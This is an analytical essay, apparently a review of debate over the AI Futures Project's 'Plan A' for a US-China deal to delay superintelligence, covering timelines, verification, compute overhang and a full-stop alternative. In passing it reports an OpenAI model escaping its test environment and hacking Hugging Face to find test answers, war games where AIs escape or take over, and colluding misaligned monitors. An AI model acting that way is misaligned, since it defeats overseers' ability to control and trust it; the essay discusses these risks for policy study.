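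The team behind the plan sharply shortened its AI timelines in less than three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. By *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs and fire its human researchers than do the reverse. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The METR report was the main reason for the change. They also extrapolated a graph Anthropic had recently shared of how much of its research and development AI has automated over time. That method points to late 2027, without counting any speed-up from the automation itself. Mowshowitz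 (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Other evidence suggests a slower pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, although most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, preliminary data had raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI. These figures predate the METR study, and a slower pace than *AI 2027* predicted doesn't by itself imply that superintelligence is distant.

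Lorica notes that much of the METR study's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. The low score on the Remote Labor Index is another reason for doubt, because the commenter who cited it considers its projects unusually free of the obstacles that slow AI down in practice.

AI research needs judgement about what matters as well as skill at well-defined tasks, and no one knows how far a company can get by automating only those tasks. The November evidence is therefore stronger evidence against Saxe's comparison with radiologists than against the reader's doubt that AI would change the economy quickly. It also weakens Naam's argument from diminishing returns, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but it has no bearing on C, the other half of his objection.

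For someone in the middle, like Buterin, p should now be higher than it was in July. Unless they put C far above B, the case for preparing the controls is good. The case for imposing them at once is weaker, because nobody has tested the safeguards against abuse. But waiting has also become riskier, because if the authors' new forecasts are right, AI could surpass top experts before the 2029 deal in their scenario.

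Anthropic's safety policy offers an early test of whether triggers work. The company meets one of the policy's thresholds when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Even a numerical trigger can leave room for dispute about whether it has been met, especially when the company decides how much of the evidence outsiders may see.

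## Could the United States and China make such a deal and keep it?

Even a government that accepted the forecast and the controls would need its main rival to agree. Bryce Nyeggen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Plan A "pure fantasy" and complained that it assumes both countries will defer to the authors' "superior understanding of forum lore". Semafor's remark about a fairy tale was a gentler version of the same criticism. The criticism combines doubts about whether Washington would offer the deal, whether Beijing would accept it, and whether either would keep it for a decade.

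### Would Washington offer it?

Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal. He told 80,000 Hours in late July that American leaders are more likely to take loss of control seriously, but that a country in the lead tends to think things are fine and keep going. Prakash argued more firmly, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that America will insist on staying ahead. Another commentator, Poplicola, thought that Americans see foreign authoritarianism as the real existential threat, and that the scenario therefore underrates their hostility to China. Official policy also leans against a deal. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, President Trump's AI Action Plan treats attempts at international AI governance as "anti-American".

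Friedman doubts that even a willing president could carry out the deal. In the scenario, the president picks a strategy and the country soon reorganises its AI industry around it. But private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president could cancel it just as easily. Friedman also argues that in Plan A, America suddenly acquires China's command over industry, while China acquires America's openness to independent audits.

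Kokotajlo offers three arguments to an American official who cares mainly about the national interest. The first is that nobody can reliably control advanced AI systems. The second is that whoever controls a superintelligence could end American democracy, and even an ambitious president or chief executive can't be sure of winning the struggle for control. The third is that rivals who expect to lose everything might start a war. He thinks any one of these is reason enough. But all three depend on AI becoming extremely powerful, so they won't persuade an official who doubts that.

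Supporters also point out that political limits can change quickly. Kokotajlo cites the Trump administration, which went from opposing all AI regulation to blocking the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could get round its safeguards. Dave Kasten compares early reactions to Plan A with opinions in January 2020 on whether Trump would pay Covid unemployment benefits. Mowshowitz adds that governments then closed non-essential businesses, handed out trillions in cash and imposed vaccine mandates, all of which had seemed impossible.

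Covid is a poor guide to what two rivals can do together, though it does show that a frightened government can take drastic measures at home. Each government could impose a lockdown without anyone else's consent and lift it when the public lost patience. Relations between Washington and Beijing worsened during the pandemic, and in July 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, which Trump accused China of controlling.

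Timing was also a problem in Kokotajlo's own war games. His group has run about 100, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In quite a few of them, the United States and China agreed on a radical shutdown, often after an AI escaped from its data centre, but they usually agreed too late. Players risk nothing by agreeing, so real leaders might take even longer.

### Would Beijing accept it?

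Yishan, another commentator whom Mowshowitz paraphrases, thinks China might accept equality with America in AI but would reject a deal that locked in American superiority. Prakash agrees that China won't consent to staying behind. Mowshowitz replies that if Yishan is right, there is probably no zone of possible agreement, meaning no terms that both sides would prefer to having no deal. A car sale has no such zone if the seller wants at least $11,000 and the buyer will pay at most $10,000.

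The same reasoning applies to AI. In an example with invented numbers, America expects that without a deal it can hold China's AI strength to 70% of its own, while China expects to reach 100%. Neither will accept a deal that leaves it weaker relative to the other than it expects to be without one, unless it fears the race enough to accept a weaker position for the sake of safety.

| Ground each side would give up | Most America would allow | Least China would accept | Zone of agreement |
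|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100 | None |
| 20 points each | 90 | 80 | 80 to 90 |
| America 20, China none | 90 | 100 | None |
| America 30, China none | 100 | 100 | Equality only |

If Yishan is right that China won't accept less than equality however frightened it is, America has to make the whole concession, as the last two rows show. Yishan suggested a modified "Plan A1" that would accept this. Mowshowitz thinks that even a very wise and cooperative American government couldn't agree to it without getting a lot in return, though that might change in desperate times.

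Plan A would treat the two countries equally on the capability limit and published research, but its compute quotas favour America. Kokotajlo describes this as a trade in which America gives up its lead in algorithms and locks in its lead in chips. He says the authors have no strong opinion about the exact terms, and that anyone who finds them too generous to China can propose tougher ones.

Friedman objects that changing the terms to satisfy one government may only make the deal less acceptable to the other. The concessions that would attract Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

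One of Mowshowitz's two replies is that the scenario rebalances assets such as robots, so its authors have thought about the issue. But the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn writes in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the robot quotas also favour America, by 35% to 20%, and that China already leads in making both industrial and humanoid robots. On those figures, China would have to make concessions on robots as well as chips.

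His other reply is that the gains from a deal grow with the danger, and that parties with a lot to gain from trade often find a way to make it. In the table, more fear does widen the zone. But AI powerful enough to frighten both governments also makes a lead more valuable, so each would demand more for giving one up. Both governments also have to see the danger. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't currently take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. If neither view changes, he expects them to refuse a deal.

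He thinks they could change their minds, either because incidents alarm them or because they realise that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. 1a3orn is less sure that China will fall behind. 1a3orn's essay puts the American lead at about eight months and lists many technologies in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants and drones. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the lead was about six months, and the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months.

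One of the plan's authors conceded to 1a3orn that their explanation of why China would want a deal would be much weaker if it caught up, but added that America would then have more reason to want one, because the side falling behind usually does. That would help only if China still had a reason to agree, and in a close race both governments might expect to win.

Friedman also objects to the assumption that China will agree to a deal once it understands superintelligence. Its leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposes sensitive research and limits the Party's power.

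Topynate wanted to hear more Chinese perspectives. English-language searches turn up no response to Plan A from Chinese officials, companies or scholars, though there may be some in Chinese. Chinese writing on AI relations in general is mixed. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes China as open to international dialogue on AI safety and reports that Chinese and American experts still talk seriously about the risks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that America has moved from restricting China's access to technology to contesting dominance of the global AI ecosystem. A Chinese colleague of the Union of Concerned Scientists writer said Beijing was very concerned about social, cultural and political disruption from AI. That concern matches one of the motives the scenario gives China, but Beijing can address it through its own laws without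 letting in American inspectors.

### Who would host the data centres?

The deal needs other countries too. Kyle Corbitt found the scenario's technology fairly plausible but its politics naive. He doubted that Canadian voters would accept Chinese data centres, even if the economics were very good.

Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem if the money is good. Kokotajlo would pick a different country. He thinks several would compete for the role, because a host could demand a share of the data centres, information about what goes on inside them and some say over AI. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might otherwise get nothing. But he also calls hosting a huge concession to the host, which could destroy the chips on its soil, so each host would be one more government able to wreck the arrangement.

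Corbitt is probably right about Canadian voters, but the plan could go ahead without their support if chips were built to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Kokotajlo would like both these chips and data centres abroad, and thinks either safeguard might be enough. Some people have told him that America would never put its data centres in Mongolia, and others that politicians would distrust a technical switch.

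Taiwan is harder to replace because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the deal depends on joint control of the chip supply. Friedman lists it with South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union as parties that have their own leverage and would bargain for exemptions and security guarantees. He thinks the scenario's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" requires assuming that these conflicts won't arise.

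### Would either side keep it?

1a3orn's main complaint is that Plan A explains in detail how the two countries would watch each other's chips and could destroy them, but says almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban it, but their Chinese counterparts disagree. The president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

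Most agreements narrow what the parties can fight about. 1a3orn gives the example of the World Trade Organization's dispute system, which is meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would. 1a3orn suggests that Plan A lacks such a procedure because none would suit both countries. With two members there is no tiebreaker, and neither would want to give anyone else the deciding vote.

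The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better idea. In the meantime, they thought open research and the threat of destruction were a big improvement on having no deal. That may be true, but 1a3orn's objection was that leaders would hesitate to sign, because they would be trading a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that their main rival could cripple their economy.

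A country might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain if both sides lost their chips. China might also worry about an unstable American president. 1a3orn adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas the warning of a dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Friedman fears that such exposed sites would tempt each side to strike first during a false alarm.

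Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours raised the opposite worry, which she credited to Tom Davidson. If AI made up most of the economy, both countries might be afraid to destroy the chips, and one that cheated could count on that. Kokotajlo agreed this could happen. He imagined a new president who favours AI, some real progress on alignment, and American companies continuing towards superintelligence while other countries were "too chicken" to respond. He thought this would still be better than the present course, because people would have had several more years to prepare.

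These worries probably apply to different stages of the deal. Destroying the new data centres costs least in the early years, so the threat is most believable then and a false alarm is most dangerous. By the late 2030s, destroying them could mean economic ruin, so a country planning to cheat might not believe the threat. Kokotajlo argues that the rising cost also gives both sides more reason each year to keep the deal. That argument works as long as both gain from the deal, but not if one comes to think it could win a race outright.

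Friedman makes the related point that inspections can reveal whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the deal as its leaders and relative power change. From 2029 to 2040, the deal would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. About ten of Kokotajlo's war games began with both countries already wanting something like Plan A, so they didn't test whether the countries would agree to it. These games went much better on average than the others, but in roughly two of them governments limited compute without opening up research and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then let the companies race again, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

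A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, a research group, said that anyone who gave such arrangements even a remote chance must be unaware of the long history of failed international coordination. That overstates the record. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. But Plan A would be harder to keep than a treaty on one class of weapon that both countries could do without, because it would cover AI, which the paper predicts will become the basis of the whole economy.

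Kokotajlo prefers to compare the plan with the Second World War, when the Americans and Soviets went from enemies to allies, with their staffs in constant contact and Soviet spies still inside the Manhattan Project. The alliance is a good example of cooperation without trust. But it also had an obvious common enemy, and it fell apart soon after victory.

### What odds do the authors give?

After publication, Kokotajlo raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his odds of Plan D, the near-full-speed race, from 30% to 20%, according to Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare on 3 August. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. Frazier attributed the change to an incident in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo also said he was encouraged by a petition in which about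 1,000 AI company employees asked for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the petition.

Plan A gained only three percentage points while Plan D lost ten, so most of Plan D's loss went to other outcomes. In their write-up of the July interview, Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors' estimates for "Plan A (or something like it)" ranged from 5% to 20%, up from 3% to 15% at launch. The looser wording may account for part of the increase.

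These odds cover only whether governments adopt the plan. If the authors' 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years is right, Kokotajlo's 18% falls to about 9% for a deal that is adopted and avoids both for ten years. The 3% at the bottom of the launch range falls to less than 2%. Kokotajlo also gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

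He doesn't expect that catastrophe to come mainly from cheating. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe is safe, probably in the early years, when they know least. He ranks a breakdown of the deal second, which is puzzling given a 48% chance of collapse or impairment, unless he is ranking only the routes to disaster. He thinks a breakdown would leave the world no worse off than if there had never been a deal, but Davidson disputes this.

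### What should the United States do now?

Kokotajlo told both podcasts that he now regrets not putting domestic regulation before the deal with China. He thinks that Beijing would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some sacrifices, and that the benefits of regulation wouldn't have to wait for a treaty.

His most specific proposal is a limit on how AI companies use their compute. He guesses that they use about half of it for research and training, and would require them to use 20% for that and 80% for serving customers. He estimates that this would slow progress by 25% to 50% and make AI slightly cheaper to use. He also wants the government to hire AI experts, protect whistleblowers, make companies reveal more about how they train their models, and have intelligence agencies track AI chips.

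He would either enforce the ban on selling certain chips to China or repeal it. Even the Chinese government can't find some smuggled chips, so it might be unable to prove that it was keeping a deal it sincerely wanted.

He also wants companies to start building verification equipment, which he thinks would cost less than $10 billion for development and initial production. Without it, inspectors could still check that chips were switched off, but the economy would lose the use of them for the 6 to 18 months a crash programme would take to build the equipment. Friedman is more doubtful about the schedule. By the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and monitoring hasn't started or is behind, yet the scenario covers nearly all the world's AI chips within about three years.

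The United States could start at home without Beijing's permission, but China might then catch up. Kokotajlo thinks China would gain only a little, because its companies rely on American ideas that they copy, steal or extract from American models' answers. He says he hasn't worked this out in detail. If the gap is two or three months, Chinese companies would soon run out of American work to copy and need to rely on their own. A smaller gap would also weaken China's main reason for wanting a deal, though it would strengthen America's.

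Friedman supports stronger domestic regulation too, but would approach China in small steps. He suggests crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers, limited access to civilian data centres and some relief from export controls in return. The American and Chinese presidents' joint pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control is a modest precedent, which Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* describes as terse but striking. Small steps would let each government learn whether the other keeps its word, but they would take years, and there may not be that much time if the authors' latest forecasts are right.

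## Would a ten-year delay make superintelligence safer?

A deal could last for years and still leave the world worse off if researchers used the time badly or if the delay made a later race more dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies won't delay superintelligence unless governments make them. The introduction to its *Plan A* says the group doesn't expect the winner of an AI race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily.

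Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks a delay of a few months would be too short. He expects several changes of method between today's AI and superintelligence, each with many training runs, and researchers may have to stop at some of these points and start again with a different design. He added that making AI safe may itself take extra time, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. He thinks it is probably impossible to align a superintelligence while developing it at maximum speed.

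Most critics who took up this question agree that alignment needs time, but they doubt that Plan A would use the time well, or that the deal would leave the world safer if it ended early.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson raised the compute overhang problem when he commented on a draft of the scenario, and he explains it in full in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The deal stops a software-driven intelligence explosion just before it begins, around 2030. If the deal later breaks down, the explosion can still happen, with far more chips available.

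Davidson takes his growth rates from one of the plan's supplements. In it, the stock of compute grows about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030, making it roughly 100 times as large by the start of 2033. Slower growth multiplies it by about another 100 by 2040. He also cites the group's estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The two tenfold rises by 2033 therefore make it 25 times as fast, and the four by 2040 make it 625 times as fast, which he rounds to 600.

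| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year | The same, if 10% of the year is unavoidable waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 365 days | 365 days |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours | 37 days |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time, however many chips there are. If a researcher has to wait a week for an experiment's result, a larger data centre doesn't shorten the wait. The last column illustrates this objection with an invented figure. The fivefold estimate may already allow for some of this, since it is less than ten, but fixed waits matter more as everything else gets faster.

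The calculation also assumes that the fivefold estimate stays constant over a 10,000-fold range and that whoever breaks the deal can use as large a share of the world's chips as before. The scenario's own chip counts are lower than Davidson's. They rise about 200-fold between the search of 2029 and 2034, whereas his rates would give about 600-fold from 2030 to 2034. With the scenario's counts, an explosion in 2040 would be about 300 times as fast. Kokotajlo spoke on the podcast of one or two orders of magnitude more compute, which would make the explosion 5 to 25 times as fast.

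The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but most of these versions leave people at most weeks to notice that something has gone wrong. Besides chips, algorithms could also contribute to an explosion. Under Plan A, companies publish algorithms that governments then ban as too dangerous, and a country that left the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries also become able to start an explosion as the 2030s go on. Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable, because a government that suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to cheat first.

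The overhang adds less risk if the risk is already high. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, the overhang could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Suppose the deal has a 50% chance of lasting, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it does. Even if its collapse meant certain catastrophe, the total risk would be 52.5%. By Lifland's estimates, a near-full-speed race carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, so someone who agrees with him should still prefer the deal. But someone who thinks a race carries a 10% risk should reject the deal if its collapse would carry a risk above 15%.

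Peter McCluskey, the LessWrong reviewer who largely endorsed the plan's advice, isn't sure that speed is a major cause of risk. He expects people to learn more about aligning AI every year, which would lower the risk. He also says an intelligence explosion needn't run at top speed, since the people and AIs involved have some influence over it. This is a good reply if the deal fails in 2039, but a weaker one if it fails in 2033, when the stock of compute has already grown 100-fold but the expert-level AIs that are supposed to do most of the alignment research don't yet exist.

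### Would a rival destroy the chips?

Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to remove most of the overhang if the deal fails. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) for states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks complained under the announcement that the scenario should have cited their paper, and the group apologised and promised a footnote.

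Davidson doubts that a rival could act fast enough. If the intelligence explosion takes a week or two, inspectors who need several days to be sure of a violation may be too late. The cheating country could copy its models and algorithms out of the data centres as it went, then start rebuilding with a big lead. It might also have secretly disabled the chips' shut-off mechanism and sent troops to defend the sites. He suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. He would also have AI companies everywhere train their models not to look for weaknesses in the verification system, though he admits this is tricky because people need to find those weaknesses to fix them.

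If Europe caught up and became a third power, some of its data centres would probably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. America could then no longer stop a European project by itself, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that America could not prevent.

Davidson is most worried that if one country cheated, the other would choose not to respond. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from firing, which is what everyone wants. Under Plan A, if America cheated, the same fear could keep China from destroying American data centres, because America would then destroy China's.

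The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to America. In 2040 China has 20% of the world's compute to America's 35%, but the protected reserves match the 8% to 80% balance from before the deal. China would go from having more than half as much compute as America to having a tenth as much. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would have to destroy the other's chip factories and AI-run industry, which Davidson thinks would amount to most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and that the pressure against this destruction would be far greater.

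His possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm much more dangerous. It would also mean trusting AIs with an enormous decision before the scenario's alignment science is ready.

The plan's shut-off codes may offer a gentler option. If chips that stopped for lack of a code could restart once the codes resumed, a suspicious government could withhold its codes for a week while it investigated. Its rival would probably do the same, and both economies would suffer, but neither country would have to destroy anything. This would make governments less hesitant to act, but it wouldn't work against a country that had already disabled the mechanism.

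*AI 2040: Plan A* answers Davidson's objection about the overhang with the threat to destroy the chips. That threat becomes less believable as the decade goes on, while the growing overhang makes his objection stronger.

### More chips or better software?

Davidson would at first do the opposite of Plan A. Governments would ban building new AI chips and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better software. This would leave much less hardware to fuel a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone at Lightcone suggested a similar "Plan A*" and guessed that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years. One reply rated it among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

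The software approach has two drawbacks, which are why Plan A favours chips. A company with plenty of chips can use a very large model that reasons in readable English, whereas a company short of them may need a smaller model that reasons in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Software also leaks more easily, which Davidson would limit through better security and by favouring algorithms that work only on very large clusters or special hardware.

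He says he doesn't know which approach is safer, but he argues that governments that start with software can add chips later, while those that start with chips would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories to change course. None of the replies answers this well, though Plan A does have a political reason to prefer chips, since it relies on the resulting growth to keep the deal popular.

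Regulating software could also be very hard. A commenter under the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect that the company's model has become cleverer, though the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased European models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, other companies have copied the technique. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, but was much more confident that they could control physical things such as chips and factories.

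This is a problem for both approaches. Plan A needs regulators to hold software back while chips multiply, and Davidson's alternative needs them to let software advance at a careful pace. If the commenter is right, the alternative is still safer, because a regulator's mistake would do less damage with fewer chips in the world.

Davidson's other big worry is that Plan A would help China win a race if the deal failed. By then China would have caught up in algorithms and nearly caught up in compute, and he fears that a decisive Chinese lead would probably produce a single global dictator. Still, he thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this one, and says he is sympathetic to it overall.

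### Can AI stay at expert level?

The plan also relies on holding AI at the level of top human experts for about five years. On the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, Mitchell Porter argued that this is impossible. He thinks that once millions of such AIs are at work, superintelligence will follow within a few years.

A defender of the plan asked who would build superintelligence during the delay. Under Plan A, legal research would be open to inspection, and a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use expert-level AIs for research without the monitors noticing. The best guess in Plan A is a 10% chance that a secret project would develop expert-level AI undetected before 2040.

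A reader commenting on the announcement couldn't see why such a project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies were about a year from finishing. The reply was that the project would have too few chips, about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research.

These figures are about people who cheat, but Porter also worried about the AIs themselves. "A million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event," he answered, and no amount of regulation would keep them within the political order. Another commenter was more hopeful because several companies' AIs would monitor one another, and a trick that fooled one family of models probably wouldn't fool them all, but accepted that this protection would fail if all the monitors were misaligned and worked together.

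In a similar exchange under the announcement, a defender of the plan said the pause would have to start at a lower level if control stops working before AI reaches expert level, and last longer if alignment takes more than a couple of years after that. The sceptic replied that control would work only on AI that predates reasoning models, and that OpenAI's first reasoning models may have been the point of no return.

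This flexibility helps only if regulators can tell that control is failing. Another critic doubted that dozens of companies would apply the best safeguards every time, year after year. Suppose 30 companies run expert-level AIs for five years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of permanently losing control of them. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company fails is about 14%. If each company's annual risk is 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 1.5%. Spreading AI among many companies protects against monopoly, but it also makes it more likely that at least one of them will lose control.

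McCluskey expects alignment to be modestly easier than Plan A does, but he worries about the plan's dependence on lie detectors, which become reliable in the scenario in 2037. He puts the chance of reliable lie detectors arriving in time at about 70%. He also points out that an AI could sincerely believe it was aligned and be wrong. He asks why misaligned AIs would keep the bargains people make with them in 2035, two years before anyone can check their honesty.

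One author gave such lie detectors about a two-thirds chance in a world that pauses at expert level, and said they weren't important to whether Plan A is a good idea. But another reply in the same thread listed them among the technologies that would make people very confident by 2040 that no secret project existed. The plan could probably work without them, but the final step to superintelligence would then be riskier.

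### Plan A or a full stop?

If expert-level AI is hard to control, governments could avoid building it. Lifland prefers Plan A to a shutdown (Plan S), mainly because a deal might collapse before a shutdown had produced much safety research. He estimates a 35% to 40% chance that the deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years.

Lifland's figures also suggest that the deal would grow more secure. Combined with Plan A's estimate of about 48% over ten years, they imply that a deal that survives its first five years has a 13% to 20% chance of failing in the next five. That would fit Lifland's tentative guess that more capable AI would help stabilise the deal.

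Mowshowitz reports that Raymond Arnold also stressed how long a deal would hold. As an invented example, suppose alignment needs 50 years of work by unaided humans, and AI makes the work go five times as fast. Alignment would take 10 years under Plan A and 50 under Plan S. Only Plan A would succeed if the deal lasted 12 years, but both would succeed if it lasted 60, and Plan S would avoid the danger of running millions of expert-level AIs in the meantime. Lifland accepts that Plan S might be better if the deal were very unlikely to fail. Even then, he would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

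Nate Soares doesn't accept that AI would speed up the right work. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nothing like modern methods can safely produce superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to heed it. But he doesn't consider an attempt at Plan A completely fatal, because if people were especially competent and lucky, it might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance.

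Plan A leaves room for such a switch, since its second halt can continue as long as alignment remains unsolved. Leaders could keep AI at expert level without taking away anyone's dividend, which would make stopping there easier than shutting AI down. But Soares's argument depends on a failure that is frightening enough to change leaders' minds and small enough to survive. The failure Kokotajlo considers most likely, in which regulators approve an unsafe AI by mistake, might give no warning.

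Supporters of Plan S also think it would be easier to carry out. One LessWrong commenter summarized it as a rule against training new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea, whereas Plan A requires regulators to keep making fine judgements about what is safe. The commenter cited human cloning as a technology the world has held back. McCluskey thinks this argument underestimates the difficulty. He expects that slowing AI research tenfold would take intrusive surveillance, because nobody could draw a clear line between forbidden research and ordinary computer science.

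Plan S, as the scenario describes it, may have an overhang of its own. A reader noticed that it lets chip factories and chip research continue, so a deal that failed after several decades could lead to an even faster intelligence explosion. Others proposed dismantling the chip industry as well. One guessed that rebuilding it and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Another noted that China, after years of trying to make its own machines for printing advanced chips, had a prototype by 2025 but no working chips.

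An author called this version plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with hardly any other chips. The proposer answered that chips wear out, perhaps after about five years, and that a secret project would find it harder to take over a world without robots and giant data centres. I think this is the strongest form of Plan S, because it would slow a breakdown and give governments time to renegotiate. But it would require much more political will and give up the growth that helps hold Plan A together.

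One reader wanted to use a long shutdown to make people more intelligent, for instance through genetic engineering, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. An author replied that a large improvement across the whole population would take at least 40 years, and that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very clever.

### Does open research help more than it harms?

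In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra explains why open research would help the people who check AI companies. When METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, it had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish. Staff could ask about specific dangers, such as whether models reasoned in neuralese, but they could not ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

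Confidentiality also limited what METR's staff could talk about with each other. For months only a small group could discuss everything the companies had shared, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could join. In one exercise, an employee spent three weeks hiding from his manager what he was learning.

With total transparency, outside scientists could repeat the companies' experiments and investigate things they hadn't known to ask about. Cotra thinks enforcement would become almost trivial, because rival researchers could point out unsafe work as it happened. They would also be more likely to notice if a company had trained an AI to be secretly loyal to it.

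METR's experience is good evidence that outside reviewers need to see more, but not that everything must be public. Cotra accepts that full openness would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited system of outside audits, and especially favors placing reviewers inside companies. That would keep some of the benefits of openness with less risk of spreading dangerous methods, though fewer people could check the work.

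A commenter under the announcement thought publishing AI research would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many important advances spread because companies published them, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Plan A predicts that publication would slow development, because a company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to pay for the research. Both effects are likely, since companies would spend less on new algorithms but the good ones would spread faster. A second commenter worried that people could use published techniques to improve open-weight models they had already downloaded, which governments couldn't recall.

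The first commenter wanted to restrict AI research as governments restrict nuclear secrets, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that those two governments would still know the methods and are also the best placed to run a large secret project. Secrecy would do more than openness to stop small groups, but it would give the public and other countries less chance of noticing what the two governments are doing.

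A government that broke the deal would gain little advantage over its main rival from published research, because the rival would have read the same papers. The race that followed would be faster for both, but safety researchers would have had years of better information by then. I think openness helps safety more than it helps a government that cheats, as long as powerful AI still needs huge numbers of chips. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If someone found a method that could produce superintelligence on a few thousand chips, publishing it would be a disaster. Inspectors from several countries could read new research before its release and hold back such a discovery, but the inspectors' governments would then know about it.

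## How far did the discussion spread beyond American AI circles?

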